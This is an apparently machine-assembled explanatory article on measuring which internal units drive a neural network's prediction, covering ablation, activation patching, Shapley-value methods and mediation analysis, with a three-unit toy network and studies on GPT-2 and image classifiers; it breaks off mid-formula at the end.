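# Simulating alternative internal states of a neural network to find which units drive a prediction

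## How replacing internal values turns a network into a causal experiment

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that govern those operations. Engineers choose the training procedure but not the resulting computation, and a finished network contains no record of which internal parts matter for a given prediction. Interpretability researchers often look for those parts by changing some of the network's internal values by hand, running the rest of the computation with the changed values, and comparing the new output with the old one.

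Researchers came to this method fairly late. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace interest in networks' inner workings to 1986, when the paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, also included an examination of every weight in a small network. As networks grew, researchers turned to visualisation and to probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property of the input from a network's internal values. Both methods find associations rather than causes. Around 2017 and 2018, researchers began to publish studies in which they forced internal parts on or off and observed the effects.

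### Units, activations and the forward pass

In the simplest kind of network, neurons stand in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes this for a whole layer at once:

a(l) = σ( W(l) · a(l−1) + b(l) )

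Here a(l) is the list of values in layer l, W(l) and b(l) are the layer's weights and biases, σ is the nonlinear function, and a(0) is the input. A common choice of σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output. A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input.

A unit is any internal part of a network that a researcher can change separately, such as a single neuron. In an image network, it may also be a convolutional filter, which detects one local pattern across the picture. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, it may be an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, or the output of a whole layer. A unit may also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher can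 test single neurons one by one without extra tools, but that n neurons form 2^n possible groups, and that finding a useful direction requires an additional tool such as a classifier.

A network with three units is enough to show most of what follows:

y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3)

When all three units have activation 1, the output is y = 2 + 1 = 3. Only the larger of h2 and h3 affects the output, so lowering just one of them leaves y at 3.

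### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a formal description of which variables determine which others. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines it as having four parts: exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, whose values follow from other variables; a deterministic function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. A trained network fits this definition. The input is exogenous, the activations and output are endogenous, and the layer equations with their trained weights are the functions. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) states as a proposition that every feedforward network has a corresponding structural causal model. The same holds for a recurrent network, which feeds its own state back into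 itself, once it is unrolled over time steps. The paper's method then eliminates the hidden neurons by substitution and computes effects only for input neurons. Studying the effects of internal units requires keeping the hidden layers in the model.

Causal experiments on a neural network are unusual because every equation is known. The weights are all stored on disk, the same input gives the same activations every time, and researchers can run the network twice with a single value changed. In medicine, researchers have to estimate the equations from data, and nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without the drug.

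An intervention sets a unit to a chosen value and recomputes everything after it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) formally defines this as replacing the equations of the chosen variables with constants and leaving all other equations unchanged. In the three-unit network, setting h1 to 0, usually written do(h1 = 0), cuts h1 off from the input but keeps the rule y = 2·h1 + max(h2, h3), so y becomes 1. The resulting activations (0, 1, 1) are a counterfactual state because some of them differ from those the actual input produced.

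In causal theory, "counterfactual" has a stricter sense, which Bleher sets out in three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the outside conditions behind an observation. The second, action, is to change the chosen variables, and the third, prediction, is to work out the effects of that change through the equations. Abduction is the hard part when studying a patient, but it is trivial for a network because the outside condition is the input, which the researcher supplied. Researchers can therefore rerun a network to answer a question about one particular prediction, not just about averages.

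The resulting state may be unrealistic, because there may be no input that produces (0, 1, 1). Bleher objects to plain zeroing for this reason. He instead changes the input until the chosen neurons are inactive, then runs the unchanged network on it. He also observes that intervening on single neurons reveals causal links to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring diagram. Researchers therefore learn almost nothing from finding that a link exists, but they can learn from its size. McGrath and colleagues add that treating a network as a causal model of its own computation does not imply that the network has learned a causal model of the world.

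### The procedure in four steps

Nearly all the methods for measuring a unit's importance by intervention follow one recipe.

1. Choose the set of units S to change.
2. Draw replacement values r for them from a replacement distribution Q.
3. Set S to r and recompute everything downstream. Units that do not depend on S keep their activations.
4. Compare the score m of this run with the score of the actual run.

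The score is whatever number the researcher has picked to sum up the outcome. Averaging the difference over draws gives the importance of S:

I(S) = E over r drawn from Q of [ m(actual run) − m(run with S set to r) ]

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the difference for a single input in the same way, then average it over the inputs that represent a behaviour. The sign is a convention. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a unit that supports the output gets a negative number in their work and a positive one here.

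Ablation is an intervention meant to remove a unit's information. Its simplest form sets the unit to zero, so Q puts all its probability on one value and a single run is enough to compute the unit's importance. With y as the score, zeroing h1 lowers y from 3 to 1, so h1 has importance 2. Zeroing h2 alone leaves y at 3 because h3 is still 1, and zeroing h3 alone also leaves y at 3, so each has importance 0. Zeroing both lowers y to 2, so the pair has importance 1.

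The single effects do not add up to that 1 because it is an interaction effect, meaning that h2's contribution depends on the value of h3. The one-at-a-time results correctly show what happens when only one unit is removed, but they do not mean that h2 and h3 do nothing. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough alone. Shapley values are one way to divide the joint effect between the units. They average each unit's contribution over every order in which the units could be added.

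In activation patching, the researcher copies a unit's activation on one input into the run on a different input. According to Barez and colleagues, the replacement values usually come from a corrupted version of the prompt, altered to add or remove one specific piece of information, though some studies use zero or the unit's average activation. The choice of replacement values can change the result a good deal, even with the units and the score held fixed.

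Patching works in two directions. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five language models a short record with a website's domain name and IP address. One prompt asked for the address, and a control prompt with the same record asked for the website's category. Copying an attention head's activation from the control run into the address run tests whether the head is necessary. If it is, the probability of the right address should fall. Copying the activation the other way tests whether the head is sufficient. If it is, the address should become more probable even though the prompt asks for the category. Since both prompts contain the same record, the record cannot cause a difference between the runs.

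### How many draws are enough

When Q is a distribution over several values instead of a single value, I(S) is an average that one has to estimate. Suppose the replacement for h1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Replacing h1 with 0 lowers y by 2, while replacing it with 1 changes nothing, since h1 was already 1. The importance of h1 is now 1, half of what zeroing gave, because it measures the average effect of randomizing h1 instead of the effect of turning it off.

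Each draw gives an effect of either 0 or 2, so the standard deviation per draw is 1. The standard error of an average over n draws is that standard deviation divided by the square root of n. With 100 draws it is 0.1, and a 95% interval runs about 0.2 to either side of the estimate. Halving the error takes 400 draws. A three-unit network doesn't need sampling because one can list both cases, but a language model's replacement activations could come from more prompts than anyone can list. McGrath and colleagues replaced whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with activations from 15 other prompts. On average, this removed the layer's direct contribution, but single replacements differed substantially, so they concluded that the procedure needs a reasonably large sample.

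Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the whole matter as a problem of statistical estimation. For a score between 0 and 1, a classical bound due to Hoeffding says that

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

draws will put the estimate within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. To pin down the coin-flip importance of h1 to within 0.1, on a scale running from 0 to 2, one sets ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 and gets 738 draws. The ordinary normal approximation would ask for about 385. The bound is more expensive because it holds for any distribution of effects in that range.

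The guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes n beforehand. Someone who checks the running average after every hundred draws and stops once it looks good loses the guarantee. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stay valid however often one checks them. A version that narrows when the observed effects vary little can need far fewer draws than the Hoeffding version. He tested it on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, by restoring a set of 13 attention heads in corrupted runs. This version needed 102 draws to certify that the heads recovered at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on average, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875.

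Testing many units raises the risk of false positives. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. If none of them had any effect and a researcher tested each at the 5% level, about seven would look important by chance. The simplest correction Asiaee lists is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of units tested.

More draws for one prompt give no information about other prompts. Suppose a second input gives the three units the activations (1, 1, 0). The output is again 3, but zeroing h2 now lowers it to 2, because h3 is 0 and no longer compensates. The importance of h2 is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second, with no sampling noise in either value, so the average of 0.5 is wrong for both inputs.

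Real networks show the same spread. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact effects in GPT-2 Small for every connection between units on every input of one task, and found that the effect of a given connection varied widely from input to input. They therefore describe a component's causal effect as a random variable, although the effect is fixed for any one input and replacement. Researchers who select the highest-scoring connections as the "circuit" behind a task can get a different circuit from a fresh sample of prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of instability, and also finds that rewording the same prompts can produce substantially different circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend bootstrap resampling, which means rerunning the analysis on many datasets drawn with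 replacement from the original one and reporting how much the results vary.

Even a narrow interval estimates only one particular quantity. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a pruned version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, while swapping in activations from other images. The two networks agreed on 99% of trials when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 69% when the chance was 50%. Neither number is more correct than the other, so readers need the swap rate to know what was measured.

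### The network's answer and the correct answer

The score m must also refer to an outcome, which could be either the network's answer or the correct answer. People easily confuse the two.

Suppose the three-unit network outputs class A when y is at least 2 and class B otherwise, and the input's true label is B. On the actual run, y is 3, so the network wrongly outputs A.

| Units set to 0 | y | Drop in y | Class | Correct? |
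|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | – | A | no |
| h1 | 1 | 2 | B | yes |
| h2 | 3 | 0 | A | no |
| h3 | 3 | 0 | A | no |
| h2 and h3 | 2 | 1 | A | no |

h1 is the most important unit when importance is measured by the output, with a score of 2. When importance is measured by accuracy, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, h1 scores 0 − 1 = −1, because the network gets the answer right without it. The scores differ because h1 did the most to produce the prediction, and the prediction was wrong. The output score is the one to use for explaining what the network did, and the accuracy score is the one to use for finding the units that make it reliable.

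Averaging over inputs can hide the harm a unit does on some of them. Suppose ten inputs have these same activations, nine with true label A and one with true label B. Zeroing h1 cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, so h1 appears strongly helpful on average, even though it caused the network to misclassify the input labeled B.

McGrath and colleagues score the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model ranks highest, whether or not it is correct, while Kadir and colleagues score the log-probability of the correct answer's first token. The two tokens are the same on prompts the model answers correctly, and much interpretability work uses only such prompts. They differ when the model is wrong, and these errors are often what people most want explained.

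The last row of the table shows another problem with accuracy as a score. Removing h2 and h3 together lowers y by 1 but leaves the class at A, so accuracy does not change. A graded score captures such changes, and the usual one in language models is the logit difference. A logit is the raw number a network assigns to a possible answer before it converts these numbers into probabilities, and the logit difference is the logit of one answer minus that of a rival. Asiaee uses a standard test case, the indirect-object task, where the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". An intervention that raises both logits equally doesn't change the score, which is useful for studying how the model picks between the names. In the three-unit network, y − 2 can serve as the logit of A minus the logit of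 B, and subtracting the 2 changes none of the effects.

Measuring importance with a logit difference still requires choosing which answer comes first, the one the network prefers or the true one. When the prediction is wrong, swapping the two answers flips the sign of every importance.

### Why correlation gives a different ranking

Recording a network's activations on many inputs and looking for units that correlate with the outcome would take much less work than replacing their values, but it can fail to show which units drive the outcome. Suppose half of all inputs switch on all three units in the three-unit network and the other half switch them all off. Then y is either 3 or 0, and each unit predicts it perfectly. Ranking the units by correlation produces a three-way tie, whereas zeroing them one at a time on an "on" input gives 2, 0 and 0.

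The correlational figure is too big even for h1. Inputs with h1 at 0 have an output 3 lower than inputs with h1 at 1, but setting h1 to 0 lowers the output by only 2. The remaining 1 comes from h2 and h3, which those inputs also switch off. Correlation can also miss an effect. If h1 were 1 on every input, it could not correlate with the output, but setting it to 0 would still lower the output by 2.

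Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims by the evidence behind them, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activations in some layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect on refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of attack. One can also ask what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied, but the answer applies only to that forward pass.

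Kadir and colleagues put the two kinds of ranking side by side in the five models they tested. Their "neurons" are the single dimensions of an attention head's output, and they compared only neurons inside heads that had already passed their causal tests. The causal ranking zeroed one neuron at a time and measured the average fall in the log-probability of the correct domain name or IP address. The correlational ranking used information gain and never touched the computation. It sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins and asked how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt was a record-lookup question or an ordinary one:

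IG = H(label) − Σ over bins b of P(b) · H(label given b)

where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The top-ranked neuron was the same under both methods in one model out of five. In three models the methods agreed on the head but picked different neurons inside it, and in the fifth they picked different heads.

This is good evidence that the two rankings are not interchangeable, but it does not show that causation is the reason, because the methods differ in other ways. Ablation tests a neuron's effect on the correct answer, while information gain measures how well its value identifies the type of prompt. A neuron could clearly mark a prompt as a lookup question and have no part in copying out the address. Ablation also zeroed the neuron at every position in the text, whereas information gain used its value only at the last position. The results come from a single run per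 model, with no interval around the ranks, so some of the first-place results may have been near ties.

Kadir and colleagues also trained a detector on the neuron with the highest causal ranking in each model, to see whether its activation alone could distinguish lookup prompts from other prompts. In Qwen3-8B, this detector scored only 0.665 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a detector using the entire head scored 1. This does not show that the ablation ranking failed, because a detector measures how well an activation correlates with a label, not whether it causes the prediction. Where the rankings disagree, they suggest that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal, much as h2 and h3 do. Zeroing one neuron at a time cannot confirm this, so they propose ablating several at once as further work.

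## Switching off combinations of units: Shapley values in image and language networks

Zeroing units one at a time gave h2 and h3 an importance of 0 in the three-unit network, although removing both lowers the output. One can test every group of units in a network that small, but a large network has too many groups to test. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) instead switched off random combinations of units, which were convolutional filters in image networks. They measured each network's performance on labelled images and averaged the results into a single number per filter.

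### How the formula divides a score

The averaging rule comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns when the amount depends on who takes part. Here the units are the players, and the network's score is what they earn. Let N be the set of all n units and V(S) the score when only the units in S are working. The Shapley value of unit i is

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ over all S without i of [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

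where |S| is the number of units in S and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that the other units can form. Each bracket holds the gain in score from switching i on when S is already on. The formula averages this gain over all groups of one size and then over all sizes, from no other units to all of them. Switching the units on in a random order, noting how much the score rises at i's turn, and averaging over all possible orders gives the same number.

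In the three-unit network, h1 adds 2 no matter when it is switched on. h2 adds 1 if it is switched on before h3 and nothing if it is switched on after, so its average contribution is 1/2, as is h3's. The values 2, 1/2 and 1/2 sum to the output of 3. Removing one unit at a time gave 2, 0 and 0, which leaves 1 of the output not assigned to any unit.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by its properties. They want the values to add up to the network's score, and they impose three further conditions:

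- A unit that changes the score in no combination gets zero.
- Two units that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values.
- If one score is the sum of two others, such as accuracy on two test images, a unit's value for the sum is the sum of its two values.

Only the Shapley formula satisfies all of these conditions. The proof breaks any score into pieces, one for each group of units, and a piece counts only when every unit in its group is on. The second condition requires each piece to be split equally among the units in its group, and the third allows each unit's shares to be added up.

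This also explains how Shapley values divide interaction effects. When units are either 0 or 1, max(h2, h3) equals h2 + h3 − h2·h3, so the pieces are 2 for h1, 1 for h2, 1 for h3 and −1 for the pair h2 and h3. The −1 comes from the overlap between h2 and h3 and is split equally between them, so each has a Shapley value of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

The Shapley values add up to the full network's score minus the score of the empty network, which has every unit off. When the score is accuracy, this sum can differ a lot from the full network's score. For example, when the true label is B and the three-unit network wrongly outputs A, the Shapley values for accuracy are −1, 0 and 0. They sum to −1 because the full network scores 0 and the empty one scores 1. The empty network is right only because an output of 0 counts as B.

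### Estimating the values

An exact calculation for three units takes eight runs. Inception-v3, the larger of the two image classifiers that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its output layer, and the number of possible combinations has 5,183 digits. A shortcut to the exact values is unlikely, because Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025) point out in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* that exact calculation is NP-hard without assumptions about the structure of the score.

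Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate the Shapley values and aim only to identify the k most important filters, with k set to 100. To disable a filter, they hold its output at its average over a set of validation images. This removes the filter's information about the current image but still gives later layers a signal of typical size. They do not change the network's weights. Their algorithm runs as follows.

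1. Start with the full network and draw a random order of all its filters.
2. Disable the filters one after another in that order. After each step, measure the score and credit the drop to the filter just disabled.
3. Once the score falls below a set threshold, stop measuring and credit the remaining filters with zero for this order.
4. Update each filter's average contribution and put a confidence interval around it.
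5. Draw a new order and repeat, but measure only the filters whose interval still contains the current k-th largest average. Stop when there are none left.

The first two steps alone give an unbiased estimate. For h2 in the three-unit network, 100 random orders give a standard error of 0.05.

The third step, truncation, stops disabling filters once the network breaks down, which happens quickly. Disabling a random 10% of the filters is enough to ruin Inception-v3, and SqueezeNet breaks down after losing about 20% of its 2,976 filters. Truncation avoids more than nine-tenths of the runs on Inception-v3. It also means that a filter is credited only in orders where its turn comes before the breakdown, which is about one order in ten for Inception-v3. The values for that network therefore mostly measure how much a filter matters when between none and a tenth of the other filters are already disabled.

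The fifth step borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on those that clearly pay badly. Each coin corresponds to a run of the network. On SqueezeNet, the bandit step needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. On Inception-v3, the whole procedure took 21 hours on a cluster of 100 machines.

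The confidence interval deserves a closer look. After t samples, its half-width is

√( 2 · ln(2/δ) · variance / t ) + (7R/3) · ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)

where δ is the permitted chance of error and R is the range of possible contributions, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. They ran 3,000 orders on Inception-v3 with δ = 0.1. With those numbers the second term alone is about 0.0023. The network's accuracy is 74%, so the average filter's share is about 0.00004, more than fifty times smaller. Ghorbani and Zou themselves call the bounds pessimistic. The case for their ranking rests less on this guarantee than on the close match with plain sampling on SqueezeNet, and on what happens when one removes the top filters.

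That match is also a weaker test than it looks, because it covers all the filters rather than the top 100. Kolpaczki and colleagues found that an algorithm that estimates every value well does not necessarily pick out the top k well, and the reverse. Picking the top k depends on the difference between two units' estimates, and the variance of a difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2·Cov(a, b)

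If both estimates come from similar combinations, they tend to be too high or too low together. Their covariance is then large, so much of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The paper's own sampling method is based on this idea. Using similar combinations does not make either estimate more accurate on its own.

### Removing the top-ranked filters

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values on half of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and tested them on the other half. Most values were close to zero. Disabling the ten filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, disabling the top twenty cut it to 8%, and disabling the top thirty reduced it to chance. Disabling twenty random filters made no difference.

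They then replaced overall accuracy with recall on a single class, meaning the share of that class's images the network recognises. Before ranking the filters for a class, they set aside the 20% that mattered most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 top-ranked filters from the rest sharply reduced recognition of that class but left overall performance intact. For zebras, one critical filter responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to the shape itself and another to people with bare arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. The method is right to credit the arm filter, because the network does rely partly on bare arms to recognise dumbbells, even though it shouldn't.

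Two other experiments used Shapley values to repair a network. In the first, SqueezeNet had learned to classify faces as male or female from photographs of celebrities, but it correctly classified only 54.7% of black women in a test set balanced by sex and skin colour. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the filters' values using accuracy on that test set as the score, then disabled the filters with the most negative values. Accuracy rose to 81.9% on black women and fell slightly on the original celebrity photographs.

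Ghorbani and Zou describe these filters as responsible for the bias, which is a slightly stronger claim than the results support. Average accuracy on the balanced set rose by 6.8 points. The set has four groups of roughly equal size, so the gain for black women accounts for nearly all of that rise. White women also gained substantially, so accuracy on men probably fell or hardly changed. Removing the filters may mostly have made the network more likely to output "female", which would still be an improvement but would not mean that the filters respond to skin colour.

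In the second repair, an attacker altered each image imperceptibly so that Inception-v3 would assign it to a randomly chosen wrong class. The score was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Disabling the 16 filters with the highest values cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. These values had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with those for ordinary accuracy, so a filter's importance depends heavily on the score. Ghorbani and Zou do not claim that this is a real defence, because an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack on the modified network. However, attacks designed on other networks became 37% less successful on average.

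They compared their results with those of neuron conductance, which estimates a filter's importance from gradients instead of removals.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Recall on carousels after removing the top 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on balanced faces (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters to remove to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
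| Accuracy on unaltered images afterwards (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The carousel figures come from 25 test images, so each image accounts for four percentage points. The tests also somewhat favour Neuron Shapley, because it ranks filters by how much removing them harms performance when other filters are already missing, and each test removes several filters together. A good result shows that the top filters are jointly necessary, but it is weaker evidence of what any one of them does in the intact network.

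### A contribution to every pixel and every token

Neuroscientists had already been using the same formula under the name Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA). Keinan et al. (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied it to a neurophysiological model and to data from experiments that reversibly deactivated parts of a nervous system. Here, as in Neuron Shapley, each unit gets one number because the score is a single number.

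A version of MSA from 2025 keeps the network's whole output instead. For each output element p, which may be a pixel or the logit of a token, the Shapley formula applies with the value of p as the score:

φ(i, p) = average over orders of [ output p just after i comes on − output p just before ]

Each unit then has a contribution map with the same shape as the output. The maps of all units add up to the actual output minus the output with all units off. Each run of the damaged network produces all the pixels at once, so an image of a million pixels needs no more runs than a single score. The additivity condition also lets us combine contributions without new runs. For example, subtracting a unit's contribution to the logit of "John" from its contribution to the logit of "Mary" gives its Shapley value for the difference between the two logits.

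Its developers tested this version on small layered networks, image generators and Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. In the small networks, regularisation (a training constraint that discourages needless complexity) concentrated the computation in a few hubs. Mixtral's layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them. MSA identified experts specific to particular languages. In the image generators, MSA found the reverse of the usual hierarchy in image classifiers, where early layers handle simple features and later layers complex ones.

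A unit's contribution map is an average of differences between images, and most of those images come from a generator with many of its units switched off. The map therefore may not resemble anything the unit adds to an image when all the other units are on.

Language models have so many units that some researchers simplify the formula as well as sampling it. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes approximate Shapley values for the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a small language model, on 500 school mathematics problems. The approximation is pairwise, so it ignores interactions among three or more heads. The heads with the highest values cluster in layers 8 to 16 of the model's 22.

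Ignoring interactions among more than two units can make Shapley values badly wrong when units are redundant. Suppose an output is max(h1, h2, h3), with all three units at 1. This output splits into 1 for each unit, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. Each unit's exact Shapley value is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. Leaving out the triple's term gives 0, so a pairwise calculation would give none of the units any credit.

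### Active units and contributing units

It is risky to judge a unit by how strongly it responds, as researchers often do. In the three-unit network, all three activations are 1, but h1 contributes four times as much as h2. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used MSA to study how much a unit's activity and contribution can differ.

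They began with 30 sine waves feeding into a single artificial neuron. When the neuron only added the waves up, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When the neuron also doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it passed the sum through tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions no longer had the shape of the waves, because how much the function squashes one input depends on all the others. For example, with two inputs of 2 and 1, the output is tanh(3) = 0.995 and the Shapley values are about 0.60 and 0.40, so the input that is twice as large contributes only about one and a half times as much.

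The main experiment used a network of 36 recurrently connected units, trained to continue a chaotic time series. Fakhar and colleagues compared each unit's activity over time with its contribution over time. The correlation between the two ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across units. One unit contributed considerably to the output even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Activity and contribution differ partly because the output layer multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, so a large weight can turn a faint signal into a large effect, and partly because the units have nonlinear effects on one another.

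Fakhar and colleagues let the output layer retrain after each removal to keep the damaged network stable. An ordinary intervention keeps every other equation fixed, so a contribution measured with retraining partly reflects how well the remaining units can learn to compensate. They also ran a version without retraining and report that retraining did not affect the overall pattern. The gap between activity and contribution is therefore well supported, but a particular unit's curve depends on whether the output layer was retrained.

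### What combinations add to single removals

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches. They evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They removed each neuron and each connection on its own, then used MSA with 1,000 random orders.

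Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect on the score, although MSA ranked it first among the neurons. Cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than any other single removal, even though removing the neuron also removes that connection and ten others. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the most critical contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit each other and themselves. A neuron that has lost its self-inhibition may do more damage than a silenced one because it can still send out a misleading signal.

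The two methods also disagreed about which neurons lowered the network's score. Removing either of two neurons on its own improved the score, while MSA gave a negative value to a different neuron. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results, although removing only neuron 0 still correctly shows what happens if that neuron alone fails. MSA is more useful for finding units whose effect the rest of the network can hide.

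### What the average costs

The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to every number of switched-off units, from one to all. Half of the weight therefore goes to networks with more than half of their units off. A trained network never enters these states when it processes an ordinary image, and training never optimised its behaviour in them.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make this objection about input features in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, and it also applies to internal units. They also explain why it is hard to avoid. One could fill in the missing values only with ones that plausibly occur alongside the remaining values, but then a feature that doesn't affect the output can still receive credit because it helps predict one that does. This would also require modelling how all the features vary together, which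 is an enormous task for thousands of filters.

Training with dropout can make the Shapley average easier to defend, because random combinations of missing filters then resemble states that occurred during training. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet this way, switching off filters at random with probability one half. Its Shapley values were more tightly concentrated around zero, and it still worked after they removed almost half of its filters, starting with the lowest-ranked. Removing the 30 highest-ranked filters still ruined its performance.

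A second drawback is that the formula divides every interaction equally among the units involved. If the output is the product h1·h2, with activations 10 and 0.3, the output is 3 and falls to zero when either unit is set to zero. Each unit gets 1.5, half the product, and the split would be equal whatever the activations were. Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for products of independent features that average zero. They also question additivity, one of the conditions that uniquely determine the formula, and quote game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient", a weaker reason for adopting it than fairness.

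Shapley values also depend on what one counts as a unit. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about a beetle that grows long wings at a certain temperature if it carries either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations at that temperature, the Shapley value of the temperature is 2/3 and that of each mutation is 1/6. Counting the two mutations as one factor lowers the temperature's value to 1/2. Researchers make the same kind of choice when they group a network's filters into blocks.

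### One prediction and many combinations

As Ghorbani and Zou use it, Neuron Shapley scores performance over many images, so its values describe how much a network depends on its filters across a dataset. One can also compute the values for a single image. By additivity, a filter's value for the dataset is the average of its values for the individual images. As with single removals, that average can be wrong for every input. For example, h2 gets 1/2 on (1, 1, 1) and 1 on (1, 1, 0), which averages to 3/4.

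Even for a single image, a unit's Shapley value may not be what someone wants to know about the prediction. On the input (1, 1, 1), h2's value of 1/2 is an average of 0 and 1, and no single removal or addition changes the output by 1/2. The value divides the output among the units, which is as much a matter of bookkeeping as of cause and effect. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that people usually want one contrast explained, such as why the network answered A rather than B, and that an average over every possible contrast gives little weight to that one.

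*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some functions, an input feature irrelevant to a prediction gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem partly to including combinations of features that should not count towards an explanation.

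The three-unit network has a simple version of the problem. When h1 is 1, the output is at least 2 for any values of h2 and h3 between 0 and 1, so h1 guarantees class A and h2 is irrelevant to the class. But h2 still gets a Shapley value of 1/2 when y is the score. Scoring the class instead gives h2 the expected 0, so a better choice of score solves the problem in this case. The 2023 results are more serious because they concern exact Shapley values for the prediction itself, although they do not show how often trained networks behave like the functions in the proofs.

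Other measures stay closer to the actual prediction. The degree of responsibility, for example, depends on the smallest number of other changes needed to make a unit decisive. For h2, only one change is needed, switching off h3. The Shapley value averages this case with all the others, including those in which h1 is off and the network would have given a different answer anyway.

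## Splitting an effect by the units it passes through: gender bias in GPT-2

A Shapley value divides a network's whole score among its units, but often we want to explain only why two inputs give different outputs. The language model GPT-2 gives "she" a higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that", and the reverse after "The man said that". Only one word differs between the inputs, so its effect must pass through the network's neurons and attention heads to reach the output. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues measured how much of the effect passes through each neuron and attention head. Mueller and colleagues credit the study with popularising causal importance scores for these units.

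The method, mediation analysis, comes from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may affect the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In GPT-2, the changed word corresponds to the drug and a unit corresponds to the aspirin.

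### Paired prompts and three effects

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 prompts. They paired each prompt with a copy in which "man" or "woman" replaced the profession, whichever went against the stereotype. The score was a ratio of probabilities:

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

For the nurse prompt, "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, which raises y to about 13.1.

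Let y(nurse, z from man) be the score when the network reads the nurse prompt but unit z has the activation it had on the man prompt. The three effects are then

- total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
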